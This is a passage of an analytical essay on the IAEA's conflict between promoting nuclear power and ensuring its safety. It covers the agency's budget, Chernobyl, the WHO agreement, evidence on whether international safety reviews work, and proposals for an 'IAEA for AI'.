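Under Article II of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, the agency must seek to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity". It must also ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its assistance for military purposes. Article II doesn't mention safety, but the agency's functions, listed in Article III, include adopting "standards of safety for protection of health".

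The agency both promotes and controls nuclear technology because of a bargain over weapons. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an international agency to share peaceful nuclear technology. The few countries that had the technology would share it with the many that wanted it for electricity and medicine, and in return the recipients would accept checks that they weren't using it to make bombs. All 82 states at the 1956 conference on the agency's Statute supported the text.

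The founders expected the agency to handle nuclear material itself. It could store uranium and plutonium supplied by some members and pass them on to others, and its safety standards would apply to whatever it supplied. The standards are therefore compulsory only in work that the agency carries out or assists. But governments mostly bought reactors and fuel directly from one another, so the compulsory part of the system covers far less than the founders planned.

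### Departments and money

Separate departments now handle nuclear energy, safety and security, and safeguards, all under one Director General. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) shows how the agency divides its money. Compulsory contributions fund most of the regular budget. The last column adds technical cooperation, capital spending and work for which the agency still needs donors.

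| Programme | Regular operating budget, 2026 (€ million) | Share | All resources sought (€ million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear power, fuel cycle and science | 47.7 | 11% | 91.3 |
| Nuclear techniques for health, food and the environment | 48.5 | 11% | 152.8 |
| Nuclear safety and security | 42.8 | 10% | 139.1 |
| Verification (safeguards) | 171.4 | 39% | 223.7 |
| Policy, management and administration | 94.6 | 22% | 117.3 |
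| Management of technical cooperation | 31.1 | 7% | 34.6 |

Promotion gets 11% of the regular budget if only the first row counts, and 29% if nuclear techniques and technical cooperation count too. Both figures are approximate, because the first row includes waste management as well as help with new reactors, and the larger total includes cancer treatment, which has little to do with power plants. It is more useful to compare the programme on the safety of nuclear installations, which gets €12.2 million, with the one on nuclear power, which gets €11.0 million. The agency therefore spends roughly as much of its members' compulsory contributions on reactor safety as on supporting nuclear power.

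Safety and security depend more on donors than nuclear power does. The safety and security department has €61.3 million of planned work that the regular budget doesn't cover, compared with €22.9 million for nuclear power. Most of the department's shortfall, €43.0 million, is for security.

Member states still argue over the original bargain. In May 2026 the Group of 77 (2026), which speaks for developing countries, called promotion, safety and safeguards equally important and asked the agency to focus more on promotion. The European Union, in the EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026), stressed safety, security and safeguards and said that safeguards would probably need more money. It also backed technical cooperation. The IAEA calculates members' contributions to safeguards separately, but safety has no such protection and shares the rest of the budget with promotion.

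### Soviet reactors, before and after Chernobyl

In 1983 a single IAEA department handled both nuclear energy and safety. Its head, Semenov, had worked at the Soviet Union's first nuclear power plant. In *Nuclear power in the Soviet Union*, an article for the IAEA's magazine, he praised the RBMK, the reactor type used at Chernobyl, and wrote that its many separate cooling circuits made a serious loss-of-coolant accident "practically impossible". About a month earlier, a KGB officer had written in an internal note that the Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl plants were "the most dangerous", because it was practically impossible to build a protective shell around their reactors (Samoylov (1983)).

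The article is embarrassing, but it is limited evidence against the agency. The magazine labelled it a personal view. Semenov is not known to have seen the KGB note, and the 1986 accident began with a surge of power, not a loss of coolant. It is an inference that the agency's promotional aim led him to write the article, and a Soviet official might well have praised Soviet reactors while working for any organisation. Still, Semenov was in charge of both nuclear energy and safety, and he was reassuring readers about a design with a serious flaw.

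Soviet experts presented their explanation of the Chernobyl accident at an IAEA meeting in Vienna in August 1986, blaming the operators almost entirely. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the Director General, found this plausible and published a report based on it the next month. That autumn, *The Soviet Union and the development of nuclear power* (Petrosyants, 1986) gave an overview of Soviet nuclear plans and an account of the accident.

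INSAG corrected its account six years later, in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). The Soviet experts had not told the meeting about a fault in the emergency shutdown system. Each control rod had a length of graphite attached below the part that absorbs neutrons. When a rod was fully withdrawn, 1.25 metres of water lay beneath the graphite. This water absorbed some neutrons, so when the descending graphite pushed it out, the reaction in the bottom of the core briefly sped up. Pressing the shutdown button could therefore make a surge worse. Engineers had discovered the effect at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. The chief engineering organisation had said it would restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods, but it never did.

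INSAG also found that some of the operators' supposed violations did not break any rules. For example, nothing prohibited them from running the reactor continuously at low power. INSAG still considered some of their decisions very poor.

INSAG admitted that in 1986 it had "made no attempt to generate alternative scenarios", which was a failure of scrutiny. In its 1992 report, it explained that the Soviet Union controlled the evidence, which would have caused the same difficulty for an agency concerned only with safety. This explanation is simpler than the one critics can infer, that the agency welcomed an account that blamed a few operators instead of a whole class of reactors. INSAG had also warned in its first report that some details would probably turn out to be wrong, and the IAEA published a correction much harsher on the design and the Soviet regulator.

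### The agreement with the World Health Organization

The most persistent accusation concerns a 1959 agreement between the IAEA and the World Health Organization (WHO). The IAEA's *Relations with Specialized Agencies* (1958) reproduces the text its Board had approved. If either organisation plans work on a subject in which the other may have a substantial interest, it must "consult the other with a view to adjusting the matter by mutual agreement". Each may also withhold information it received in confidence.

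Campaigners read this as a veto over research on radiation and health. Inter Press Service's *Fukushima, Chernobyl Raise Questions about WHO's Role* (2011) reports that IndependentWHO, a coalition of campaign groups, blamed the agreement for the WHO's alleged failure to act for people exposed to radiation. A summary by KFF, an American health policy organisation, says the coalition called the WHO "subservient" to the IAEA. Down To Earth's *At atom's mercy* says the agreement led the WHO to suppress information about Chernobyl. The magazine quotes the clause as requiring "mutual consent", which sounds more like a veto than the actual wording does.

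The text requires the two organisations to consult and try to agree, but doesn't say what happens if they fail. It also preserves the WHO's right to concern itself with "international health work, including research, in all its aspects". If they can't agree on a revision, either can end the agreement by giving at least six months' notice before the end of a year. The WHO's *Agreements with Other Intergovernmental Organizations* includes a 1948 agreement with UNESCO, the UN's education and science body, that has a similar clause, so the nuclear industry did not invent the formula to silence doctors. The IAEA's version is broader, though, because the UNESCO clause applies only when it is unclear which organisation is responsible for something.

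The WHO has denied since at least 2001 that the agreement limits its independence. The Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung, a German political foundation, quotes and disputes this denial. The Independent reported that the WHO's head, Margaret Chan, met protesters in May 2011 and promised to find out why the proceedings of a 2001 meeting on radiation and health, with experts from both agencies, had never been published.

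The unpublished proceedings are a fair reason for suspicion, though organisations also fail to publish papers out of neglect. Showing that the IAEA used the agreement as a veto would require a letter or minutes in which it objected to a particular study and the WHO gave way. Without such a document, the clause shows only that the IAEA could have objected. Still, a health body arguably shouldn't have to consult a promoter of nuclear technology before studying how radiation affects people.

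### Fukushima and the new expansion

The agency's conduct in 2011 is weaker evidence of bias than its critics suggest. It depended on Japan for information, and its Director General publicly pressed for more. He then proposed reviews of randomly chosen plants, which an agency trying to protect the industry would be unlikely to suggest. Governments removed the proposal from the Action Plan.

Later arrangements with the Fukushima authorities drew more criticism. According to the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung, neither the IAEA nor its local partners, including Fukushima Medical University, may publish the other's confidential material without consent. This restriction is documented, but the claim that they used it to hide health findings is an inference. Many organisations protect confidential information in this way, but it was a poor choice in a region where residents had good reason to distrust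 official reassurance.

The agency openly promotes nuclear power. In the foreword to the 2026–2027 budget, Grossi described nuclear technology as offering "clean and precise solutions" and cited commitments to triple nuclear capacity. The budget calls the mention of nuclear power in the outcome of the 2023 UN climate conference "historic". It includes the Atoms4NetZero programme, which helps interested governments fit nuclear power into their energy plans. In October 2025, Grossi highlighted both the rapid growth of peaceful nuclear technology and the agency's work on public safety, according to UN News' *UN nuclear watchdog highlights Iran, Syria and Ukraine as key global tests* (2025).

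It is much harder to show that this advocacy weakens the agency's safety work. The main risk is probably in countries new to nuclear power, where one part of the agency helps a government plan its first reactor and another may later have to tell that government that its regulator isn't ready. The agency also supports owners who want to run old reactors for longer, and it sends teams to check whether those reactors are ageing safely. Its teams do criticise such plants, as they did at Oskarshamn in Sweden and Rooppur in Bangladesh, but outsiders can't tell whether the teams would have been harsher working for a different organisation.

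### A Russian regulator for the energy department

In November 2026 a proposed appointment also brought the agency's reputation for independence into question. On 16 November Grossi sent the 35 members of the IAEA's Board a note proposing Alexey Ferapontov as head of the Department of Nuclear Energy, according to ABC News' *Ukraine criticizes IAEA plan to appoint sanctioned Russian official to senior post* (2026), an Associated Press report. Ferapontov was deputy head of Rostekhnadzor, the Russian regulator that has licensed three of Zaporizhzhia's reactors under Russian law. The post was vacant because the agency had suspended another Russian, Mikhail Chudakov, in September.

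Ukraine has had sanctions on Ferapontov since 2023 over Russia's efforts to legitimise its seizure of the plant. Its foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, called the appointment "categorically unacceptable" and a serious blow to the agency's credibility. He also alluded to Grossi's campaign to become UN Secretary-General. Grossi replied that he chose people for their technical ability and was not appointing a country or a policy.

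Three days later a Russian diplomat said that Grossi had approved the appointment and Ferapontov would arrive in Vienna in early 2027. In *IAEA defends appointment of sanctioned Russian official despite Ukrainian and EU outcry*, Digges (2026) reported for the environmental group Bellona that Ukraine had demanded that Grossi reverse the appointment and that the EU had expressed regret. Greenpeace had pointed out that Ferapontov made an official visit to the occupied plant in April 2024.

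Article VII of the Statute gives Grossi, as Director General, the legal authority to make the appointment, subject to the Board's control, and bars staff from taking instructions from any government. It also makes integrity, efficiency and technical competence the main criteria for recruitment, and Ukraine relies on the integrity requirement. Ferapontov's job at Rostekhnadzor and the sanctions are documented. The claim that he would serve Russian interests in Vienna is a prediction, and some experts' suggestion of a deal with Russia is speculation.

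Ferapontov would not run the safety department or the team at Zaporizhzhia, but the appointment could still make that team's work harder. The team needs the trust of Ukrainian officials, who are unlikely to judge each department separately. But it also needs Russia's permission to stay, and passing over Russian candidates for senior posts could put that permission at risk.

### Why keep the two jobs together?

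Defenders of the dual mandate say that promotion gives countries a reason to join. The agency had 180 members in 2025, 20 more than ten years earlier, and many have no nuclear plants. These countries get help with radiotherapy or crops, and in return they pay contributions and take part in a system that also produces safety standards. The Group of 77's statement suggests that many members see it this way. No one knows whether they would leave an agency that dealt only with safety, but they would probably be less willing to pay for it.

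Assistance is also the only activity through which the agency can make its safety standards binding, so it would lose that power if it stopped helping governments. In practice the power is small. The whole technical cooperation programme, which covers everything from cancer care to waste, amounts to €129 million in 2026, while a single large reactor costs billions. A government that finances its plant from other sources can ignore the agency's condition that it meet the standards.

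A third argument is that an accident would ruin the promotional aim, as Chernobyl and Fukushima did in several countries. This gives the agency an interest in preventing accidents, but it also gives officials a reason to play down past accidents and weaknesses that might alarm the public. A Director General's term is four years, and severe accidents are usually decades apart, so the benefits of promotion tend to arrive sooner than the harm from neglecting safety.

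### Does the national rule fit a body that licenses nothing?

The United States separated promotion from regulation in 1974, when Congress abolished its Atomic Energy Commission and gave licensing to the new NRC. Japan did the same after Fukushima, taking regulation away from the economy ministry. In 1992, INSAG drew the same lesson from Chernobyl, writing that safety needs a "strong and independent regulatory regime" with enforcement powers, which the Soviet Union had lacked.

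The main reason for separating regulation from promotion is that a regulator with an interest in promoting nuclear power may license an unsafe plant or let one keep running. The IAEA's conflict of interest is less dangerous than a national regulator's because the IAEA cannot license plants or shut them down, and national regulators can set stricter standards if the IAEA's are too weak.

But the agency's influence on safety depends almost entirely on other people trusting its judgement, and a conflict of interest can damage that trust. Governments cite its missions as evidence that their plants and regulators are sound, and countries with few specialists have little other evidence. The agency's structure also resembles one it warns governments against. Its safety department answers to a Director General who campaigns for nuclear power, much as Japan's former regulator answered to a minister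 responsible for promoting it. The 2007 mission accepted that arrangement in Japan, perhaps partly because it seemed normal to people working for the IAEA.

Splitting the agency would remove this conflict but leave a larger one. Under the Statute, at least ten Board seats go to the members most advanced in nuclear technology, and a new safety agency would probably answer to the same governments. Those governments blocked random reviews in 2011, and they would still decide which plants foreign experts could visit. A promotional mandate also does not seem to rule out strict rules. The Euratom Treaty was written to help nuclear industries grow, yet it is the legal basis for the only binding regional safety law described here.

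A smaller reform would be to calculate contributions for safety separately, as the agency already does for safeguards. Safety and promotion would then no longer draw on the same money. The Group of 77 might object that this would leave promotion as the easiest part of the budget to cut.

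## Did safety improve, and what caused it

American nuclear plants almost certainly became safer after the accident at Three Mile Island, and Eastern Europe has fewer dangerous reactors than it had in 1990. It is much less clear how much international review contributed to either change. No published study seems to have isolated its effect on accident risk, partly because outsiders see so few of the review results, as Zhou and colleagues noted of WANO.

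### What each arrangement has achieved

For each arrangement, the last column of the table gives the best evidence that it changed anything. The last row covers the European Union's conditions for membership. They led to more reactor closures than any other arrangement in the table, although they were not a nuclear safety scheme.

| Arrangement | Obligation | Independence of reviewers | Publicity | Follow-up | Consequence of failure | Best evidence of effect |
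| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IAEA standards | Only where a state adopts them | No reviewers of their own | Full text | None | None internationally | National rules that copy or cite them |
| Notification convention | Legal duty to report | No reviewers | Official statements | None | Arbitration at most | Japan's prompt report in 2011 |
| INES | None | Countries rate themselves | High | None | None | None on safety |
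| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Legal duty to report and answer | Other governments, but the reviewed country must agree to the text | Low | Next meeting | Consultation | Officials' favourable survey answers |
| OSART and IRRS | None | Foreign experts, invited by the host | Usually a public report | Return visit, if invited | None | Over 95% of OSART findings resolved or on track |
| WANO | Condition of membership | Other operators | Almost none | After two years | Peer pressure | Better indicators, cause unknown |
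| European stress tests | Political agreement | Foreign regulators, who chose the plants to visit | High | Action plans | Embarrassment | Upgrades that some countries report complete |
| Euratom directive | EU law | Foreign regulators, working from national reports | High | Action plans | Court case | Regular reviews that continue without an accident to prompt them |
| EU accession terms | Condition of joining | EU institutions and foreign regulators | High | Until closure | Delayed or lost membership | Eight reactors closed |

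Most of this evidence is not about accidents. People who defend or criticise these arrangements often treat four outcomes as one: a country takes part, it resolves the reviewers' findings, it changes its rules, and an accident becomes less likely. Japan, for example, hosted a mission in 2007 but did not act on its finding about inspections. It changed its inspection rules a decade later, after the Fukushima accident, and nobody has measured whether the new inspections have made an accident less likely. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025) reports "steady progress" in improving safety, which could refer to any of the four outcomes.

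### What the indicators show

The longest public records are American. Unplanned reactor shutdowns in the United States fell from 285 in 1988 to 48 in 2019, according to *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report by NEI, the industry's trade association.

The median plant had no automatic shutdowns in a year, but a median can hide a few plants that do much worse. Most of WANO's worldwide figures have the same weakness. *A limit to improvement*, an older article in Nuclear Engineering International, reports that most of them were medians, though the figure for automatic shutdowns was a mean.

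Core damage frequency is a more direct measure of safety. It is the estimated chance, per reactor per year, of severe damage to the fuel, and engineers calculate it from a model of the ways a plant can fail. NEI's average for the American industry has fallen tenfold since the early 1990s, but some of that fall came from better models. To remove this effect, NEI ran the regulator's current models for six types of plant twice, once with recent failure data and once with older data.

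| Type of plant | Core damage per million reactor-years, older data | Same, recent data | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Westinghouse 4-loop | 98.0 | 14.5 | 6.8 times |
| Babcock & Wilcox | 74.6 | 21.2 | 3.5 times |
| Combustion Engineering | 65.8 | 12.8 | 5.1 times |
| General Electric BWR4 | 12.7 | 4.7 | 2.7 times |
| General Electric BWR5 | 12.6 | 4.0 | 3.1 times |
| General Electric BWR6 | 45.5 | 10.0 | 4.6 times |

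The average improvement was a factor of 4.3. Events that can start an accident had become about three times rarer, and components about twice as reliable. NEI has an interest in reporting good news, but the models and data came from the regulator, and an improvement this large is probably real.

The improvement is still in calculated risk. Units 2 and 3 at Fukushima Daiichi were BWR4s, one of the two types with the lowest estimates in the table. Their cores melted because of a tsunami, which nobody could have predicted from records of pump or valve failures. NEI also explains that these models assume the plant complies fully with its regulations. If a review team gets a plant to stop breaking its own rules, the real risk falls, but the calculated risk may not change.

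The NRC also studies near misses, which it calls "precursors": events or faults that raised the chance of core damage by roughly one in a million or more. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counted 74 of them from 2015 to 2024, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began, with no significant trend within the decade. Two events, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk, so even this measure depends on a few events. Hunter also reported 16 precursors involving emergency diesel generators in the last three years, which ties the record set in 1990–1992. He took the lack of any upward trend as a sign that the NRC's oversight still works. That may be right, but something other than oversight could be keeping the risk down.

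Worldwide data are more limited. The IAEA's online table *Unplanned Capability Loss Factor* gives the share of possible output that each country's reactors lost unexpectedly. French reactors lost 22.5% in 2022 and 8.0% in 2024, while Chinese reactors lost 0.5% and 0.2%. Both countries belong to the Convention and have operators in WANO, and France had hosted 32 OSART missions by 2021, so the gap shows how much national circumstances can matter when the international arrangements are the same. The 2022 figures don't show that the missions did harm or that French plants were 45 times more dangerous, because much of the French loss that year came from reactors that their owner, EDF, had shut to look for corrosion cracks in pipes, as a careful operator should.

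### Why accident counts cannot settle it

Severe accidents are the outcome everyone cares about, and there have been too few of them to reveal a moderate change in risk. Suppose that each reactor has a constant yearly chance $\lambda$ of a severe accident and that accidents are independent. The chance of seeing none in $N$ reactor-years is then

$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda N}$$

About 440 power reactors operate worldwide, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global nuclear electricity generation reaches record high for second year running*, so 20 years of operation gives about 8,800 reactor-years. If the risk of an accident is one in 10,000 per reactor-year, the chance of 20 years without one is 41%. If international review has halved that risk, the chance is 64%. Twenty years without an accident would therefore be very weak evidence that review had halved the risk, because such a record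 is only about one and a half times as likely at the lower risk.

Reliable evidence that the accident risk had halved would take centuries to collect. Over 200,000 reactor-years, or about 450 years at the present size of the world's fleet, there would be 20 accidents on average at the old risk and 10 at the halved risk. A count of 12 or fewer would then be good evidence of improvement, because the chance of a count that low would be 4% at the old risk and 79% at the halved risk.

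Severe accidents at power reactors have been less frequent since Chernobyl, but this is weak evidence that the risk fell. Reactors had run for about 4,000 reactor-years by the time of the Chernobyl accident in 1986, with two severe accidents, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, or one per 2,000 reactor-years. They have run for roughly 17,000 since, with one, Fukushima. If the risk had never changed, there would still have been about a 9% chance of at least two of the three accidents falling in the earlier period. Ending that period with an accident also inflates its accident rate. And three reactors melted at Fukushima, so counting melted reactors instead of accidents raises the later rate to about one per 5,700 reactor-years.

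Even a clear fall in accidents would not show what caused it, because a new pump and a good peer review would lower the count in the same way.

### Other explanations

The organisations closest to the American improvement mostly credit American institutions. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* lists changes such as at least two resident inspectors at every site, immediate reporting of serious events and more use of risk calculations. NEI credits the plants' owners, the NRC, INPO and rules that concentrate on the most dangerous faults. Neither list includes a foreign reviewer. That omission proves little, because both organisations are praising work that they or their members did, but they had no obvious reason to hide help from abroad.

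Some independent evidence suggests that the national regulator matters. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, found that American plants farther from the NRC's regional office had more safety incidents and staff with less emergency training, even though resident inspectors checked every plant daily. Distance may not be the cause, because remote plants may differ in other ways, such as how easily they can hire. But if a few hours' travel within one country does weaken supervision, a team that comes from abroad once in many years is unlikely to replace a national regulator.

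Kan's *Global patterns and drivers of unplanned nuclear reactor outages* covers 541 reactors in 33 countries from 2003 to 2023. The average reactor was down unexpectedly for about 344 hours a year, mostly because of equipment failures. Unplanned downtime fell during reactors' early years and was lower in countries with more operating experience and a steady construction programme. Reactors that spent longer in planned outages, a rough measure of preventive maintenance, had fewer unplanned hours. State-owned reactors also had less unplanned downtime than private ones, which weighs against the idea that the profit motive explains the improvement.

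Owners have a commercial reason to prevent breakdowns, since a reactor that shuts down unexpectedly sells no electricity. Average performance can also rise simply because bad plants close. Closures made a great deal of difference in Eastern Europe but seem to have made little in the United States. NEI checked the US regulator's indicators since 2000 with and without the plants that later closed, and the averages barely differed.

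### American outages after Three Mile Island

David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident*, made the most careful attempt to measure an improvement after a major accident. They studied 47 American plants from 1976 to 1991, a total of 5,349 periods of operation between shutdowns. Crude counts of shutdowns per year are misleading, because a reactor that spends half the year under repair has less time in which to break down. It is also more likely to do so just after a long repair. David and colleagues therefore modelled the risk of an unplanned outage at each moment of operation:

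$$h(t) = h_0(t)\, e^{\alpha_{kj} + x\beta}$$

Here $t$ is the time since the reactor restarted, and $h_0(t)$ is the risk pattern shared by all plants. The term $\alpha_{kj}$ is specific to plant $k$ in period $j$, and $x\beta$ adjusts for factors such as the time since refuelling. The change in $\alpha$ between periods measures how a plant's own risk changed.

The mean risk was 20% lower in 1980–1985 and 49% lower in 1986–1991 than in 1976–1979. Most of the improvement came from the worst plants. Twelve of the 15 plants with the highest initial risk improved significantly, compared with three of the 15 with the lowest.

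Two details suggest that the reforms after the accident contributed a good deal to the improvement in safety. Plants normally improve quickly when they are new and then level off, but these plants improved faster in their second decade, when the new training programmes and control rooms were coming into use. The gains were also largest at the plants that most worried the reformers. Bad performers often move back towards the average by chance, but if chance explained these gains, the best plants should have got worse, and they did not.

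The study can't separate the effects of INPO and the NRC, because the industry founded INPO only months before the NRC began its new programme, and both organisations set out to reduce emergency shutdowns. The NRC was also closing badly run plants, some for years. Owners benefited financially too. At the 27 plants that improved significantly, losing less operating time saved about $48 million a year in replacement electricity. The study is therefore good evidence that strong domestic oversight, including peer review, can accompany large improvements, but it provides no evidence about peer review without a regulator behind it.

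The paper also shows that its measure, outage risk, can miss serious safety flaws. Three Mile Island 1, the undamaged reactor next to the one that melted, had the lowest outage risk of any plant before 1979, but it had the same valve flaw that played a major role in the accident.

### French commissions and honest reporting

A French study gets closer to isolating the effect of outside scrutiny. Since 2006, French law has required every department (a unit of local government) with a nuclear plant to fund a commission to monitor it. At least half of a commission's members are local politicians, and the others include environmentalists, plant workers and qualified residents. They meet the plant's managers and the regulator two or three times a year and tell the public what they learn, but they cannot issue orders. Commissions that can afford experts hire them. Their budgets ranged from about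 €5,000 to more than €190,000 a year.

Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017), in *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*, asked whether better-funded commissions changed what plants did. Simply comparing plants by their commissions' funding would mislead, because a department may give more money to a commission whose plant is causing concern. The researchers therefore used changes in funding that came from errors in departments' revenue forecasts. A department that collects more revenue than it expected tends to give its commission more money two years later, and the forecast error should not affect the plant in any other way.

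Using 234 reactor-years of data from 2008 to 2015, Bizet and colleagues found that bigger budgets led plants to report more safety events, which could mean that more was going wrong or that managers were hiding less. To find out which, they looked at automatic shutdowns, which nobody can hide because the electricity stops at once. Budgets had no significant effect on these, or on the output lost to breakdowns and overrunning maintenance. The researchers concluded that managers had become more honest but not more careful, and estimated that an extra €2,000 a year raised compliance with the reporting rules by about 1%.

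One contrary result was a small but statistically significant fall in unplanned use of emergency safeguard systems. But *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance*, a later version of the study that uses records going back to 1978, again found "little or no direct effect on safety".

French commissions differ from OSART teams in that their members live nearby and are mostly not engineers, and one company owns every plant they watch. A foreign maintenance manager on an OSART team can give a plant advice about maintenance that a mayor on a commission can't. Automatic shutdowns are also rare enough that the study could have missed a modest improvement. The same problem of interpretation still applies to OSART reviews, because a rise or fall in the incidents a country reports after a review may not reflect a change in how safe its plants are.

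### Soviet-designed reactors in Eastern Europe

The clearest case of outsiders reducing the risk of an accident is the safety work that the United States and the EU funded in other countries, which went far beyond peer review. The GAO reported in 2010 that the United States had spent over $770 million since Chernobyl on nuclear safety in Russia, Ukraine, Armenia and other countries, and that the EU had spent over $1.9 billion on nuclear safety abroad since 1991. In the American programme, the Department of Energy concentrated on physical improvements to the reactors, while the NRC worked to strengthen local regulators.

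Western governments also wanted the worst reactors closed. Meredith's 2003 doctoral dissertation, *Delaying Disaster*, examined five countries that had promised to close their first-generation reactors, which had no solid containment structure, in return for further aid. The terms were fairly uniform, but the countries kept their promises to very different degrees.

Western officials tended to explain this by safety culture, meaning how seriously people in the industry took safety. Meredith found that domestic politics explained it better. A government that closes a reactor loses electricity and jobs immediately, while the benefit is avoiding an accident that might have happened years later. How leaders weighed the two depended on how stable their country's political rules were. A politician who can't tell what the system will look like in five years has little reason to accept losses now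 for a later benefit.

EU membership gave governments a stronger reason to close reactors, because it was a large, visible benefit with a timetable. Three countries closed eight reactors as a condition of joining.

| Country | Reactors | Closed | Joined the EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lithuania | Ignalina 1 and 2 | 2004 and 2009 | 2004 |
| Slovakia | Two at Bohunice | 2006 and 2008 | 2004 |
| Bulgaria | Kozloduy 1–4 | Two in 2002, two in 2006 | 2007 |

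Bulgaria shut the last two reactors it had agreed to close on the day before it joined the EU. Lithuania and Slovakia finished their closures after joining, but the closure dates were part of their accession treaty, so they remained bound to meet them.

Countries without an offer of EU membership had less reason to close their reactors. Armenia was still running its one Soviet-designed reactor in 2024, according to IAEA data, and Russia kept its Chernobyl-type reactors going. All of these countries were parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, so the Convention can't explain why some closed reactors and others didn't. Aid sometimes led to closures even without an offer of membership. Ukraine closed the last reactor at Chernobyl in 2000 under an agreement with the G7 and the EU, after years of argument over money.

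This comparison covers only a few countries and isn't an experiment. The ones that joined the EU were also richer than Armenia and better connected to other sources of electricity. But closing a reactor prevents accidents much more directly than a recommendation does, because once the fuel has cooled, a closed reactor can't have the kind of accident that people feared. If each of the eight reactors had been ten times as dangerous as a typical one, closing them would have removed about 16% of the risk from a world fleet of 440, and that reduction would not have been visible in the accident record.

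Review played a part in the reactor closures. Western European regulators assessed the candidate countries' plants before the EU settled its terms, and their judgement made it harder to dismiss the EU's demands as political. The regulators identified the safety problems, but the countries closed the reactors because they wanted to join the EU and were offered money to help pay for the consequences of closure.

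### How to measure the effect of a review

Researchers could learn much more than they have about whether IAEA missions improve safety. The main obstacle is that hosts volunteer for the missions. If plants that host them turn out to be safer, it may be because managers who invite critics also tend to run good plants. Rules that the IAEA adopted in 1960 allowed it to send safety inspectors to some of the projects it assisted, but *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime*, a 1997 law article by Washington, reports that no uninvited inspection ever took place. In 1976 the agency replaced the word "inspections" with "safety missions".

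WANO is in the best position to run a proper trial, since it already collects quarterly data on more than 400 reactors, according to NucNet. It could randomly choose half of its sites for a review every two years, the interval INPO used to follow, and keep reviewing the others every four years as usual. No plant would be reviewed less often than it is now. WANO should assign whole sites, not single reactors, because David and colleagues found that reactors at the same site usually perform alike.

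The researchers would need to decide in advance what counts as success. Reported incidents would be a bad measure, for the reason the French study shows. Unplanned shutdowns are much harder to hide and common enough to analyze. In 2019, there was about one for every two American reactors. At that rate, detecting a 20% reduction would take about 700 reactor-years in each group, which 200 reactors would provide in three and a half years. It would take somewhat longer in practice because reactors at the same site aren't independent. Three Mile Island 1 is a reason not to rely on shutdowns alone. Engineers who don't know which group a plant belongs to should also score its near misses for their contribution to core damage risk.

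OSART has too few missions for a trial of this kind. At seven missions a year, with two years of data after each, it would take about 50 years to reach 700 reactor-years if each mission covered one reactor. A smaller study could randomise the order in which waiting plants receive missions. Independent examiners could then test control room crews on a simulated emergency at plants that had just hosted a team and at plants still waiting. A few dozen plants might be enough if the effect were large.

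Existing data could give a rougher answer sooner. Kan's outage figures cover most of the world's reactors, and the IAEA publishes a list of its missions, so a researcher could compare each reactor's outages before and after a visit. But managers may invite a team just after a bad year, when the reactor's record would probably have improved anyway. Like the French study, the comparison would therefore need to use visits whose dates changed for reasons unrelated to the reactor's performance, such as the travel restrictions of 2020.

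These studies would show whether reviews improve the ordinary running of a plant, which most reviewers say is their purpose. None would measure the risk of another Fukushima, since operators in both groups could share the same mistaken belief about flood risk. The larger trial would require WANO to release results for the two groups, but not for individual plants.

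## What the nuclear model offers international AI safety

People who call for an "IAEA for AI" usually mean something like the agency's compulsory safeguards inspections rather than its voluntary safety reviews, even though many of the dangers they describe are accidents.

### Proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

The best-known early call for an international AI authority came in May 2023 from three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They suggested a body that could inspect the most capable AI systems, require audits and restrict deployment, which are powers that IAEA safety teams don't have.

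*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Writers often propose the IAEA as a model for setting standards, monitoring compliance and verifying agreements. They use nuclear power safety mainly as a model for national regulation. The review does not count how many of the IAEA proposals refer to safeguards, but the more detailed ones tend to. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) classes the "IAEA model" as treaty-based inspection, a description that fits safeguards much better than OSART missions.

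*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out one of the most detailed proposals for applying the nuclear model to AI. Each country would regulate its own frontier AI, meaning the largest and most capable models. An International AI Agency would monitor the national systems and eventually inspect data centres. Under a separate agreement, countries could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their rules.

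The chip condition is closer to the EU membership terms that got Soviet-designed reactors closed than to anything in the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which has no equivalent. The condition would work only while advanced chips stay scarce and essential. Belfield acknowledges that large improvements in algorithms would weaken the whole scheme, and algorithms have improved a great deal since 2024.

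Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, also treats the IAEA mainly as a verifier and doubts its power to enforce. The agency found Iran in violation and reported it to the UN Security Council. Sanctions and a deal with extensive inspections followed, but the United States left the deal in 2018. Powerful governments decide what happens after inspectors establish a breach. Wasil also mentions the IAEA's emergency centre, part of its safety work, as a model for spreading information quickly in an AI crisis.

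Other critics in Hatz's review object that software is much harder to track than uranium, that private companies lead the field, and that governments do not agree on the danger as they did after Hiroshima. The tracking problem matters less for a safety regime, because a government that invites reviewers is not hiding the plant from them. The lack of agreement on the danger affects both systems. In a 2025 study that Hatz covers, Boudreaux and colleagues thought a multilateral agreement was unlikely until the major powers see a common benefit in restraint.

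Chinese institutions have promoted a different structure. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025), written mainly by Chinese researchers with a Cambridge academic as co-lead, proposes a framework centred on the United Nations. China has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

### The Security Council debate of September 2026

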